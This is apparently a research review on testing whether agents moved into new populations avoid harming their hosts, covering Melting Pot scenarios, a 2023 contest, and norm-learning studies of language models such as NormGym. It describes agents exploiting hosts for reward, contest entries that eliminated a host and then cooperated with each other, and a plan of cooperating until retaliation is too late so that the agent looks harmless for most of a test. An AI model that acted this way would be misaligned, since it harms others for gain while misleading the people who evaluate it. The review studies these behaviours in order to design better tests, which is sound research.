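| **Resource A** | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| **Resource B** | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| **Resource C** | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The exploiter's score shows how much reward an agent can earn among a given set of hosts, much as the locals' performance does for a site in an ecologist's reciprocal transplant. Less reward was possible among Stravinsky hosts than among Bach hosts, and the A3C visitor also earned a smaller share of it, about a quarter compared with more than half among Bach hosts. Its home population may have settled on Bach, but only a record of what the agents played at home could confirm that.

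Melting Pot also has a scenario that moves one agent into a violent population. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn points from the walls they claim. A player that is hit drops out for the rest of the episode and loses its claims. The eight hosts had no special reward for violence, but became aggressive after training alongside players that did. Selfish A3C agents averaged 236.3 points with their own population and 27.3 as visitors, while the exploiter earned 273.4. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best plan for a visitor is often to wait until its neighbours have fought and then invade the empty rooms. A visitor could have scored poorly either because it didn't attack or because it attacked ineffectively.

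### Doing well at the hosts' expense

In Chicken, players collect resources that commit them to playing dove or hawk, and a meeting between two players gives these payoffs, with the visitor's first:

| | Host plays dove | Host plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Visitor plays dove** | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| **Visitor plays hawk** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

One scenario sends a single visitor to seven hosts that play dove. If the visitor plays hawk instead of dove, it gains 2 points at each meeting and the host loses 1. The player with the lower payoff also drops out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, so the host loses further chances to score. Leibo and colleagues nevertheless call hawk "the correct policy" for the visitor because it produces the highest main score. A peaceful agent that kept playing dove would do badly on this test.

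The next table gives the scores of the two A3C versions in Chicken and in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing.

| | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| **Chicken: one visitor among seven doves** | 70.2 | 26.4 |
| **Chicken: every player a copy** | 14.8 | 21.1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: one visitor among seven cooperators** | 30.9 | 5.7 |
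| **Prisoner's dilemma: every player a copy** | 7.1 | 19.1 |

The selfish agents do better as visitors, and the prosocial ones do better with copies of themselves. Universalization mode therefore partly corrects for the advantage agents gain by exploiting hosts. But an agent that played hawk against doves and dove against its own copies would do well in both modes, even though it showed restraint only within its own group.

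Other hosts can retaliate. In one version of Chicken, they play dove until someone plays hawk against them, and from then on they try to play hawk against everyone. The recommended plan for a visitor is to play dove almost to the end, then switch to hawk once it is too late for the hosts to retaliate. For most of the episode, a visitor following this plan behaves just like one that avoids harm. A transplant experiment that uses such hosts should therefore compare the visitor's behavior in the last steps with its behavior in the rest of the episode.

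Clean Up is a less clear case of exploitation. Seven players earn a point for each apple they eat, and apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean, but cleaning takes a player away from the orchard. In one scenario, three visitors join four altruistic hosts that spend most of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The visitors score best by eating and leaving the work to the hosts. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) argue in *Melting Pot 2.0* that this is also best for the group, because the hosts behave the same way whatever happens, so the group's total is highest when the visitors eat. Measured in apples, the hosts lose little. An observer might still think it unfair that the hosts do all the work, but the apple count doesn't measure fairness.

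### Measuring what happens to the hosts

Leibo and colleagues saw the need to look beyond the tested agents and proposed two further measures. One is the average return of the background population, which they suggest as an indication of how trained agents might affect people. The other is the equality of the hosts' returns:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |r_i^{+} - r_j^{+}|}{2m \sum_{i} r_i^{+}}$$

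In this formula, $m$ is the number of hosts, and $r_i^{+}$ is the return of host $i$, with negative returns counted as zero. If four hosts earn 10 points each, $Q$ is 1. If one earns 40 and the others earn nothing, $Q$ is 0.25.

Equality has to be read alongside the average score, because a visitor that cut all four hosts from 10 points to 2 would leave $Q$ at 1. Counting negative scores as zero also hides some harm. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player that is hit twice in quick succession loses 10 points, but $Q$ is the same whether a host ends the episode at –10 or –50.

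The average return doesn't show why hosts lost points, since visitors can lower it by shooting hosts, planting the wrong colour or getting in the way. The results are also scaled from the worst tested agent to the best, so a high value means only that the hosts did better with that visitor than with others. To estimate how much a visitor harms the hosts, an experimenter would have to rerun the scenario with another host in the visitor's place.

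Hosts earned more on average when the visitors were prosocial, except in the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play well. Prosocial visitors usually didn't make the hosts' returns less equal. In Chicken, they raised the hosts' average return a great deal but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because not every host could find a prosocial visitor to cooperate with or take advantage of.

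The prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones on average. In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, two of the three prosocial types did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but their scores fell much closer to the level of random play when they played with strangers. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to their training, in which they met only cooperators and so never learned to deal with defectors. That explanation suits Stag Hunt better than Bach or Stravinsky, where the hosts stick to one composer and a clash of conventions could cause the same drop. Sharing rewards can also make agents lazy, since each is rewarded for the others' work. The main exception was Clean Up, which only prosocial agents learned to play much better than chance. With the altruistic hosts, the prosocial A3C agents scored 380.3 and the selfish ones 91.5.

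These results date from 2021 and come from one training run for each type of agent and game, so they are weak evidence about agents today. They also don't show that prosocial agents avoid harm in the sense a transplant test requires. An agent whose training reward includes the other players' points is rewarded for not harming them, and the 2021 study didn't test whether it would still avoid harming them if it kept learning among the hosts from its own rewards alone.

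### What Melting Pot 2.0 changed

The second version has more than 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It also lets players have different roles, which determine what they can see and do. In the new Allelopathic Harvest, eight players normally prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A scenario can specify which color the visitors prefer. Agapiou and colleagues selected the green-planting hosts from a larger set of agents by how much they tended to plant green. They also added a scenario in which visitors that prefer red join hosts that plant red.

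The two scenarios resemble the two moves a transplant needs, one to strangers with a different convention and one to strangers with the same convention. They aren't a clean comparison, because a visitor that prefers red gets half as many points from each green berry as from each red one. Its score would be lower among green planters even if it adapted at once.

In the new Boat Race game, breaking a convention can also do harm. Two players row a boat together, and each can paddle or flail. Paddling is faster if both do it, but a player that paddles while its partner flails loses half a point. A visitor that flails among hosts that all paddle therefore slows itself down and costs its partner points, while a visitor that paddles among hosts that all flail hurts only itself. If a visitor from a paddling population starts flailing among flailers, it has given up a convention without making anyone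 worse off.

Agapiou and colleagues trained three runs of each type of agent. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall, though they did best in several games, including Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. The three algorithms ranked differently than in 2021, which the researchers attribute mainly to A3C having an extra network layer this time. In one set of cooking scenarios, an agent that acted at random outscored all the trained ones because it mostly stayed out of the way of competent hosts. An agent can therefore score well as a visitor without adapting to its hosts.

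### Harm and convention in the 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which 23 teams reached the final evaluation. The evaluation covered 51 unseen scenarios from Allelopathic Harvest, Clean Up, Territory: Rooms and the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals while promoting the welfare of the whole group, but they ranked teams only by the main score, the return of their own agents. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

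The organisers found that high-scoring teams often left the hosts with low returns. The problem was worst among hand-written programs, including the winner, which could tell its own side from the hosts. In a recording of the territory game, two agents from the same team first eliminated the only host and then divided the land peacefully. Anyone who saw only how those two treated each other would have credited them with restraint. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged such treatment of hosts.

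Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used the contest results to estimate each entry's abilities, including the ability to follow conventions. The organisers had already tagged each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it demanded. The model predicts an entry's score from those tags:

$$\Lambda = \prod_j \big[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho + \delta_j\,\theta_j\big]$$

$\Lambda$ is the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 otherwise. $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$ is its chance of success when the demand is absent. Suppose there were only two demands, following conventions and forgiving. An entry with $\rho = 0.9$ and a convention-following ability of 0.5 would have an expected score of 0.45 in a scenario that demands only convention-following. The researchers estimate the abilities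 from many such scores.

Some low-ranking entries were considerably better at following conventions than some high-ranking ones. The top entries stood out mostly for a high $\rho$, so they may have won by doing well where cooperation wasn't needed. These estimates still depend on the main score. The organisers listed convention-following among the behaviours they expected in Allelopathic Harvest, where a visitor can earn many points by eating what its hosts have planted. The model could therefore overestimate such a visitor's ability to follow conventions.

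Trivedi and colleagues reported what happened to the hosts, and Tešić and colleagues estimated which agents followed conventions in the same contest. Neither study compared the two results entry by entry, so we don't know whether the entries that adapted best to their hosts' conventions also harmed the hosts least.

### Recent uses of the suite

Researchers have continued to use Melting Pot, mostly for other purposes. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes agents trained to adapt to unfamiliar teammates in games including Chicken and Clean Up. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of the games, including Clean Up, to test whether a network's behaviour reflects the personality its designers assigned to it. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*,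 Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train agents to work with a partner that repeatedly moves out of sight, and include one Melting Pot world among their tests. Their agents share a single reward, so neither partner can profit from the other's loss. None of these studies measures both harm to hosts and convention-following, and no other study of the suite seems to have done so.

The organisers' next contest, in 2024, again used visitor and resident modes, but with LLM agents. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe its five settings, including haggling over prices and organising a strike. To rule out the exploitation seen in the earlier contest, they designed scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds an outcome that also benefits others. The agents entered in the contest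 negotiated with some success but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

This repair makes sense for a contest about cooperation, but it would spoil a test of harm avoidance. If exploiting the hosts never benefits the visitor, even a selfish agent has no reason to do it, so the test can't distinguish that agent from one that avoids harm. A transplant test needs to give the visitor an incentive to exploit the hosts, as Chicken does, and to record what the hosts lose when it exploits them.

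Allelopathic Harvest could be used for both halves of such a test. A visitor can plant its own colour or the hosts', and it can use its beam to freeze a rival heading for the same ripe berry. The simulation already registers hits, so the experimenter could count both these and the colours the visitor plants. None of the existing scenarios has hosts that plant green and also freeze one another over berries, but a designer could try to train some by rewarding background agents for both behaviours.

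## How newcomers learn the rules of a host population

A visitor among Melting Pot's green-planting hosts can follow their convention only if it can find out what it is. The forager that arrives with a taboo on red berries has to learn that its hosts avoid blue berries and that they eat red ones. If they shoot anyone who eats blue, the newcomer will easily notice that rule. But nobody reacts when it leaves a red berry on the bush, so it may never learn that its old taboo is pointless here.

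Agents can learn local rules from their own punishments, from a record of whom the group punishes, or from how others behave. Some of these methods are much better than others at ending a transplanted agent's old habits.

### Learning from one's own punishment

Köster and colleagues' foragers learned which berries were taboo by getting shot for eating them, and a newcomer can learn its hosts' taboo on blue berries the same way, without any concept of a rule. A single hit is ambiguous, because the newcomer may have been shot for standing in somebody's way, but over many episodes it will be hit more often after eating blue berries than after doing other things.

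The old taboo on red is harder to lose. If the newcomer eats one red berry for every thousand it passes, it has to pass many thousands before training has much data on what happens when it eats one. The taboo then persists for lack of evidence, even if the newcomer is only weakly attached to it.

Punishment can also teach an agent to do nothing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, trained simple agents in a simulated café with a hidden rule, such as a ban on leaving by one of the doors. Each agent had two goals worth 10 points each, and lost 0.1 points per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the rule. The researchers trained a separate network for a million steps on each of 50 rules, then repeated the training without the collision and violation penalties.

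| | Goals reached | Both goals reached without breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Without penalties** | 100% | 6.7% |
| **With penalties** | 10.7% | 8.0% |

The penalties hardly improved compliance, but they nearly stopped the agents from reaching their goals. The punished agents spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they did nothing else. An agent that waits through a 200-step training episode loses 20 points, the same as for a single violation. A transplanted forager that responded to penalties by only waiting would eat no red berries and shoot nobody, so it would seem to have kept both habits from home. Measuring how much it eats in total would reveal the problem.

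### Learning what the group punishes

An agent can learn more if it knows about the punishments that others receive as well as its own. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave every agent access to a record of all sanctions in its group. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with its beam, the record gains an entry containing what the first agent saw just before its decision and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval.

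Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that estimates the probability $\Psi(c)$ that a group member who sees scene $c$ will fire. Training minimises the average error over the $M$ entries:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{(c,z)} \big[ z \log \Psi(c) + (1-z) \log (1-\Psi(c)) \big]$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. If the classifier gives a 90 per cent chance of firing, the entry adds about 0.1 to the sum if the agent fired and 2.3 if it didn't.

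The classifier then shapes how the agent punishes others. The agent receives a bonus for firing in a scene where the classifier estimates at least a 50% chance of disapproval, and a penalty for firing in any other scene. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus. The agent learns to comply in the ordinary way, by trying not to get hit.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in Allelopathic Harvest, where everyone gains if the group plants berries of one colour, and in a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often and earned more than groups without it. They didn't punish less, so the gain must have come from whom they punished. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early punishment happened to favour blue and the classifiers reinforced that pattern.

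The approvals are the useful part of the public record for a newcomer that has to unlearn a taboo against red berries. Each time a host eats a red berry within range of another host and isn't shot, the classifier gets evidence that red is allowed, so the newcomer can learn this without eating any red berries itself. When the researchers let agents learn only from sanctions they had seen, groups did worse than with the public record but better than without a classifier.

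Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then declined. They couldn't establish why. One possibility is that a classifier forgets that the group punishes an offence once nobody commits it and there are no new examples to learn from. A forager transplanted with a frozen classifier, however, would still predict its home population's sanctions. It would earn its bonus by shooting hosts that eat red, harming them to enforce an arbitrary rule.

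The classifier could do worse if it kept learning among violent hosts. The agents treat every hit as disapproval, but they also shoot one another to get food. The researchers suggest that early on, the classifier may learn a pattern as simple as shooting anyone who might compete for a visible berry. A newcomer that learned this from its hosts would receive a bonus for attacking rivals. Its violence would then result from a designer's decision to reward it for punishing as the group does, and would be weak evidence of what it had learned in its original population.

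### Inferring rules from what others do

People also learn rules without seeing anyone punished. If everyone in a library walks around an empty patch of floor, a visitor will suspect there is a reason. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason like this. Lerer and Peysakhovich's drivers also learned from a few observations of their hosts, but those observations biased their training towards one side of the road without giving them a rule.

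Oldenburg and Tan start from a Markov game, a world whose state changes as several agents act in it and collect rewards. They add a set of possible norms. Each norm $\nu$ is a yes-or-no test of an agent's history $h$, with $\nu(h) = 1$ for a violation and 0 for compliance. An agent has a degree of belief $P(\nu)$ that the others follow the norm, and a cost $C(\nu)$ that it feels when it breaks the norm itself. In this norm-augmented Markov game, the agent tries to maximise

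$$R' = R - \sum_{\nu} P(\nu)\, C(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

where $R$ is its ordinary reward. The agent assumes that everyone else knows the norms and otherwise does what is best for itself. An act that looks bad for the actor is therefore evidence of a norm.

The foragers can illustrate the calculation. A host stands near a blue berry, with a red one further off. Let the near berry be worth 4 points to it and the far one 3, because of the walk. If the hosts have a taboo on blue and feel a cost of 4 for breaking it, the blue berry is worth nothing. The model assumes that an agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to $e^Q$, where $Q$ is the action's value. The chance that the host walks to the red berry is then

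$$\frac{e^3}{e^4 + e^3} \approx 0.27 \;\text{ without the taboo,} \qquad \frac{e^3}{e^0 + e^3} \approx 0.95 \;\text{ with it.}$$

Seeing the host walk to the red berry multiplies the newcomer's odds of a taboo by 0.95/0.27, or about 3.5. If the newcomer starts out 5 per cent confident that there is a taboo, its confidence rises to 16 per cent after one such observation, then to 40, 70, 89 and 97 per cent after the next four. If the red berry had been the nearer one, the host would probably have taken it even without a taboo, so the newcomer's confidence would have risen only from 5 to 7 per cent.

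By the same arithmetic, the newcomer can lose its own taboo. Suppose it arrives 97 per cent sure that everyone avoids red, and sees a host take a nearby red berry when a blue one was available further away. Its belief falls to 66 per cent, and to 11 per cent after a second such observation. A newcomer that learned only from punishment might need thousands of chances to lose the taboo. However, the newcomer would lose its restraint about firing just as quickly if that restraint were a belief about what everyone does, since the hosts fire all the time. It would keep the restraint only if the losses of others counted in $R$, or if it had some other reason of its own not to fire.

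Oldenburg and Tan put one learner among three experienced agents that followed five norms, such as cleaning a polluted river or not taking apples from another agent's territory. The learner considered 68 candidate norms. Within 300 steps, it became confident of most of the true ones without seeing any sanctions. The main exception was a duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The payer had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

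The learner also came to believe in many rules that nobody followed. By the end, it had found 83 per cent of the true norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were true, or roughly four true rules for nine false ones. Some of the false rules described patterns caused by circumstances in the environment. For example, because the others kept the river clean, the learner never saw anyone walk about while the river was badly polluted, and inferred that this was prohibited. Other false rules overlapped with true ones. The method updates each rule separately, so it doesn't account for cases where one rule already explains the behaviour that seems to support another.

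A newcomer also needs enough hosts to watch. In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties attached to a role, such as cleaning, tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Someone who transplants a forager with a special task should make sure some hosts perform the same task.

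This method works only if the local rule is on the list of candidates. In a transplant, the experimenter who writes that list decides in advance which conventions the newcomer can discover.

### NormGym

A language model doesn't need such a list, because it can put any rule it thinks of into words. NormGym, released in November 2026, tests whether a model finds the right rule. Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary rules of four kinds. Some limit where agents may go, such as which door they may leave by. Some govern how agents move, for example only on even-numbered turns. Others set how agents line up at a counter, for example in a zigzag. The rest allocate doors, seats and space, sometimes by the colour of an agent's shirt.

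The newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a café. All are scripted programs, and all but one take the shortest permitted route to their goals. The other ignores the rule, so that the newcomer can see what happens to offenders. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red cross for one step. The newcomer has its own goals, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. After each step it writes down its best guess at the rule and how sure it is. Its memory covers the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps on which it received a cross.

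Learning ends after 200 steps. The newcomer can no longer revise its last written guess, and it uses that guess in six test episodes, three in the same café and three in another building. The researchers arranged each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. Joint success means completing both errands without breaking the rule.

| | Same café | Another building |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 55.3% | 51.3% |
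| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule** | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| **Best human attempt at each rule** | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the rule, so it failed mostly because it hadn't worked the rule out. It passed 69 per cent of tests on where agents may go but only 21 per cent of tests on queues, while Claude Opus 5 passed 67 per cent of the queue tests and had most trouble with allocation. If an experimenter tested transplanted agents on a queueing convention, GPT-5.6 Sol might seem to keep to its home habits far more than Claude Opus 5 when it was only worse at working out queueing rules.

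The human figure shows that people can solve most of the tasks, which was its purpose, but it doesn't establish that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5. Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 rules, which gives about four attempts per rule, and Li and colleagues report only the best attempt at each. If four people each had a 41 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 88 per cent of the time.

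Models learned mainly from their own violations. A language model scored how well each of the newcomer's written guesses matched the true rule. The guesses improved most after the newcomer itself received a cross, less after another agent did, and hardly at all after others behaved correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must stay more than six squares away from anyone in a different colour. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents come closer 173 times without a penalty, but it revised this belief only when it received a cross for something else. Most people, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or on that and their own violations equally.

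This weakness matters a great deal for transplanted agents. Newcomers in NormGym arrive with no rule to give up, and they can discover the local rule by breaking it. But a transplanted agent with a taboo on red berries breaks no local rule by keeping it. Its only evidence against the taboo is that the hosts eat red berries and nothing happens to them, which is the kind of evidence these models used least. The agent will therefore probably learn the hosts' taboo on blue berries quite soon but keep its own taboo on red.

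Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted moves and to judge whether others' moves broke the rule. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 53 to 84 per cent on unfamiliar rules, but its joint success in the full test rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent. Even with this training, the model barely changed its guesses after watching others.

The instructions in NormGym told the models that there might be a social norm, listed the penalty for breaking it and asked them to infer it. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) measured the effect of such a hint. Eight models read transcripts of 38 invented group chats and wrote the next message in each. Every chat had an unspoken rule, such as responding to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. On average, the models followed the rule in 33 per cent of chats when they were only asked to reply, and in 46 per cent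 when told that a local pattern or norm might be relevant. Claude Fable 5 went from 47 to 82 per cent, but one model did worse with the hint. A newcomer that ignores its hosts' convention may therefore be able to learn it, but not do so unless prompted to look for one.

Stronger models have appeared since the ones in these studies. In results that accompany Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, GPT-6 Astra scored 71 per cent on reading specialised charts and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45 per cent. NormGym presents each scene partly as an image, so the newer models may well do better there too, but reading images better wouldn't necessarily make them learn more from how others behave.

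### Copying the hosts' quirks

An agent that copies whatever its hosts do regularly can fit in without learning any rules. Such an imitator behaves identically to a norm learner, which reproduces only what the hosts enforce, as long as the hosts enforce all their regular habits.

In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues gave the hosts other habits to find out which of the two a language model resembles. Two hosts and a newcomer discuss difficult multiple-choice questions, and the hosts share their answers and reasoning only with those who follow a hidden rule about how to write. The researchers used 48 such rules, including starting each message with the invented word "gramblix", using "drendal" in place of "and", and including a smiley. A newcomer that breaks the rule gets the reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more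 over 50 questions.

The newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B. Its answers were more accurate when it had access to the hosts' reasoning. With only a memory of its last ten debates, it rarely followed the rule, and replacing Gemma with a version of Claude Sonnet didn't help much. The researchers then added a second model to rewrite the newcomer's messages before it sent them, and tried four versions of this editor. One made messages resemble the hosts' transcripts, and another guessed the rule and then applied it. The other two also compared the hosts' messages with the newcomer's, and one of these kept notes on what each host seemed to believe.

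The editors helped, but they were much better at inserting a symbol than at using a word an exact number of times. One editor followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time but the rule to begin with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time, even though the two rules are equivalent in the task. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a language model will find two equally arbitrary conventions equally easy to learn.

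Wynn and colleagues then gave individual hosts quirks that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol or the word "side". The better a newcomer followed the rule, the more it also copied the quirks, and many newcomers copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the editor described it as also requiring a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Editors that looked at refused messages still copied quirks, but less.

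To see why this is difficult, suppose that the rule requires a lightning bolt and the hosts also tend to add a star:

| Message contains | Hosts' reaction | What a newcomer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Bolt and star** | Share answers | One of them, or both, may be required |
| **Neither** | Refuse | One of them, or both, may be required |
| **Star only** | Refuse | The star isn't enough |
| **Bolt only** | Share answers | The star isn't required |

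A newcomer that copies both symbols never sends the message in the last row, so it can't discover its mistake from its own experience. It could still notice that a host without the quirk also gets answers. Adding a star is a sensible precaution as long as it has no penalty.

The researchers therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the hosts long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps, so that copying the quirks would leave less room for anything else. The newcomer and its editor both knew about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply with nearly every editor, and by more than half with the strongest editing model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying and ran out of room. They contrast this with experiments in which preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying put them at a disadvantage.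 The conclusion is plausible, but the drop is only indirect evidence of copying, since long and cluttered examples could also make the rule harder for the editor to find.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a more favourable result. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step or leaving by the same door. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the rules, and it never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the other two, which both banned the use of a particular door. In one of these cases, it interpreted the pauses as a custom of queueing and giving way. The researchers conclude that simple imitation doesn't generally explain the model's success.

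| | NormGym | Community debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer** | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma-3 4B with a separate editor |
| **Rules tested** | Eight it had already mastered | Invented rules it often failed to follow |
| **Sanction** | A red cross right after the forbidden move | A refusal in reply to a whole message |
| **What lowers the score** | Missing a goal or breaking the true rule | Copying a quirk |

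Much of the difference comes from what was measured. A NormGym newcomer that copied the pauses would take longer to reach the door, but it could still complete its errands without a violation and count as a full success. In the debates, the researchers counted the copying itself. Li and colleagues also found many invented rules when they examined what the models had written down. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent of the separate rules had no basis in the true rule, and another 29 per cent only repeated the instructions. Neither kind necessarily lowers the score, because an agent can avoid a corner that nobody has forbidden and still reach the door.

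The sanctions also differ in how clearly they show what was wrong. A red cross appears immediately after one move, while a refusal could concern any feature of a long message. The instructions also help explain the difference in results. NormGym asked its models to infer a norm, but the simplest editor in the debates was told to make each message "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", so it was following instructions when it copied quirks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the editors told to find the minimal rule copied quirks as well.

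The newcomers also differed in ability, and the NormGym check covered only rules that had been easy for its model. These two studies don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in the debates. Running it there and counting copied pauses in NormGym would separate the effect of the model from that of the measure.

### Inability and imitation in a transplant

If a newcomer keeps avoiding red berries among hosts that eat them, the experimenter should check that it was able to learn the hosts' behavior before concluding that it is attached to the taboo. With an LLM agent, the simplest check is to tell it what the hosts do, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If it then eats red berries, it probably avoided them because it didn't know what the hosts do. A forager that can't read needs a different control, such as an agent of the same design that arrives without any taboo. If that agent also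 fails to learn the hosts' food rules, the failure isn't due to what the newcomer learned in its original population.

A newcomer could give up the convention and keep its restraint, which is the result the experimenter is looking for, out of ignorance. Hunger may drive it to try red berries, but if it never fires, it may never learn that firing would get it more berries and that nobody would punish it. It would then hold back without having weighed harm. To rule this out, the experimenter could make the newcomer fire a few times at the start, so that it experiences the gain, and then see whether it continues.

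The experiment needs a control for imitation. The experimenter could give the hosts a harmless, slightly wasteful habit, such as circling each bush before picking, and punish no agent for skipping it. A newcomer that starts to circle bushes, eat red and shoot its rivals is probably copying whatever its hosts do, so its shooting is weak evidence that it has learned what they permit. A newcomer that circles bushes and eats red but still doesn't shoot would be more interesting, because it copies even a useless habit but not the one that hurts others.

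## Whether harm avoidance survives the move to a new population

Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent that joins a new population will copy that population's useless habits but not its violence. Several studies have come close by giving an agent a different partner, game or record of how its group behaves, then checking whether it still avoids harming others. The agents that did so most reliably had been directly rewarded for it, while many language models behaved differently depending on who they were with.

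### Agents with a moral reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a concern for others into the reward. Two simple learning agents played a prisoner's dilemma 10,000 times in a row, each remembering only what both had done the time before. The agent's points come first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
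|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns the agent 1 extra point and takes 2 from the partner, whatever the partner does, so it is a simple case of harming someone for gain.

A selfish agent learned from its own points, and a utilitarian agent learned from the sum of both players' points. A deontological agent, which follows a duty, lost 5 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. A kindness agent gained 5 points each time it cooperated, and an equality agent earned more the closer the two players' points were.

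The researchers paired every type with every other and repeated each pairing 100 times. By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents never defected, even against a selfish partner that defected every time. The equality agent always defected against a selfish partner, because this gave both agents 2 points, a more equal split than the 1 and 4 they would get if it cooperated. It also exploited the more generous types in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, but slowly stopped when trained for longer.

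Each pair of agents learned together from scratch, so this result doesn't show whether a trained agent would keep its restraint toward defecting partners after moving to a new population. The restraint also comes from the reward, as it does for Melting Pot's prosocial agents, and here the reward function is the same whoever the partner is. Cooperating with a defector raises the pair's total from 4 points to 5, so it earns a utilitarian agent more reward than defecting would.

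The deontological agent's behaviour is harder to explain. Against a constant defector, both of its options earn nothing, and the paper's learning rule keeps their values exactly equal. Its steady cooperation with selfish partners may therefore depend on how the program breaks ties between them.

### From one dilemma to another

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested agents after training. They trained Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on a prisoner's dilemma against a program that copied its opponent's last move. They labelled cooperating "action1" and defecting "action2" in the prompt so that the model couldn't simply recall what people write about the game. They then gave the trained model four other games against an opponent that chose at random, with the options renamed "action3" and "action4". Because its choices were random,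 this opponent didn't reward harm or punish restraint, so the model faced a new partner and new games but no pressure to conform.

The model with the deontological reward almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, in any of the games. It defected mostly after its opponent had defected. The model with the utilitarian reward cooperated almost every time. Cooperation had produced the highest combined payoff in training, and the model kept cooperating even in a game where defecting would have raised the combined payoff.

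Other checks suggest that the models partly learned a habit of picking a label. Their behaviour changed when the researchers brought back the two original labels with their meanings swapped. When a prompt mentioned a game or another agent's move but gave no payoffs, the models tended to choose labels much as they had in the prisoner's dilemma. In the main test, cooperation was still the lower-numbered option, so a preference for the lower number could explain some of the apparent restraint. An agent trained this way might seem considerate in a new population only while the cooperative option kept its usual place.

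Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on selfish rewards first and moral rewards afterwards. In later tests, these models played much like those trained only on moral rewards. Moving a morally trained agent into a selfish population would reverse that order. If later rewards can largely undo the effects of earlier ones, the agent may lose much of its moral training, but the study did not test moral rewards followed by selfish ones.

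### Honest and cheating rivals

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models without any extra moral training. Its simulation, MoralSim, uses the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which two players decide how much to put into a pot that grows and is then split equally. Each game had a neutral version and three versions with a story. In the first story, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, rival companies could violate their users' privacy, and in the third, they could make a cheaper, polluting cleaning product. The opponent either always did the right thing or never did.

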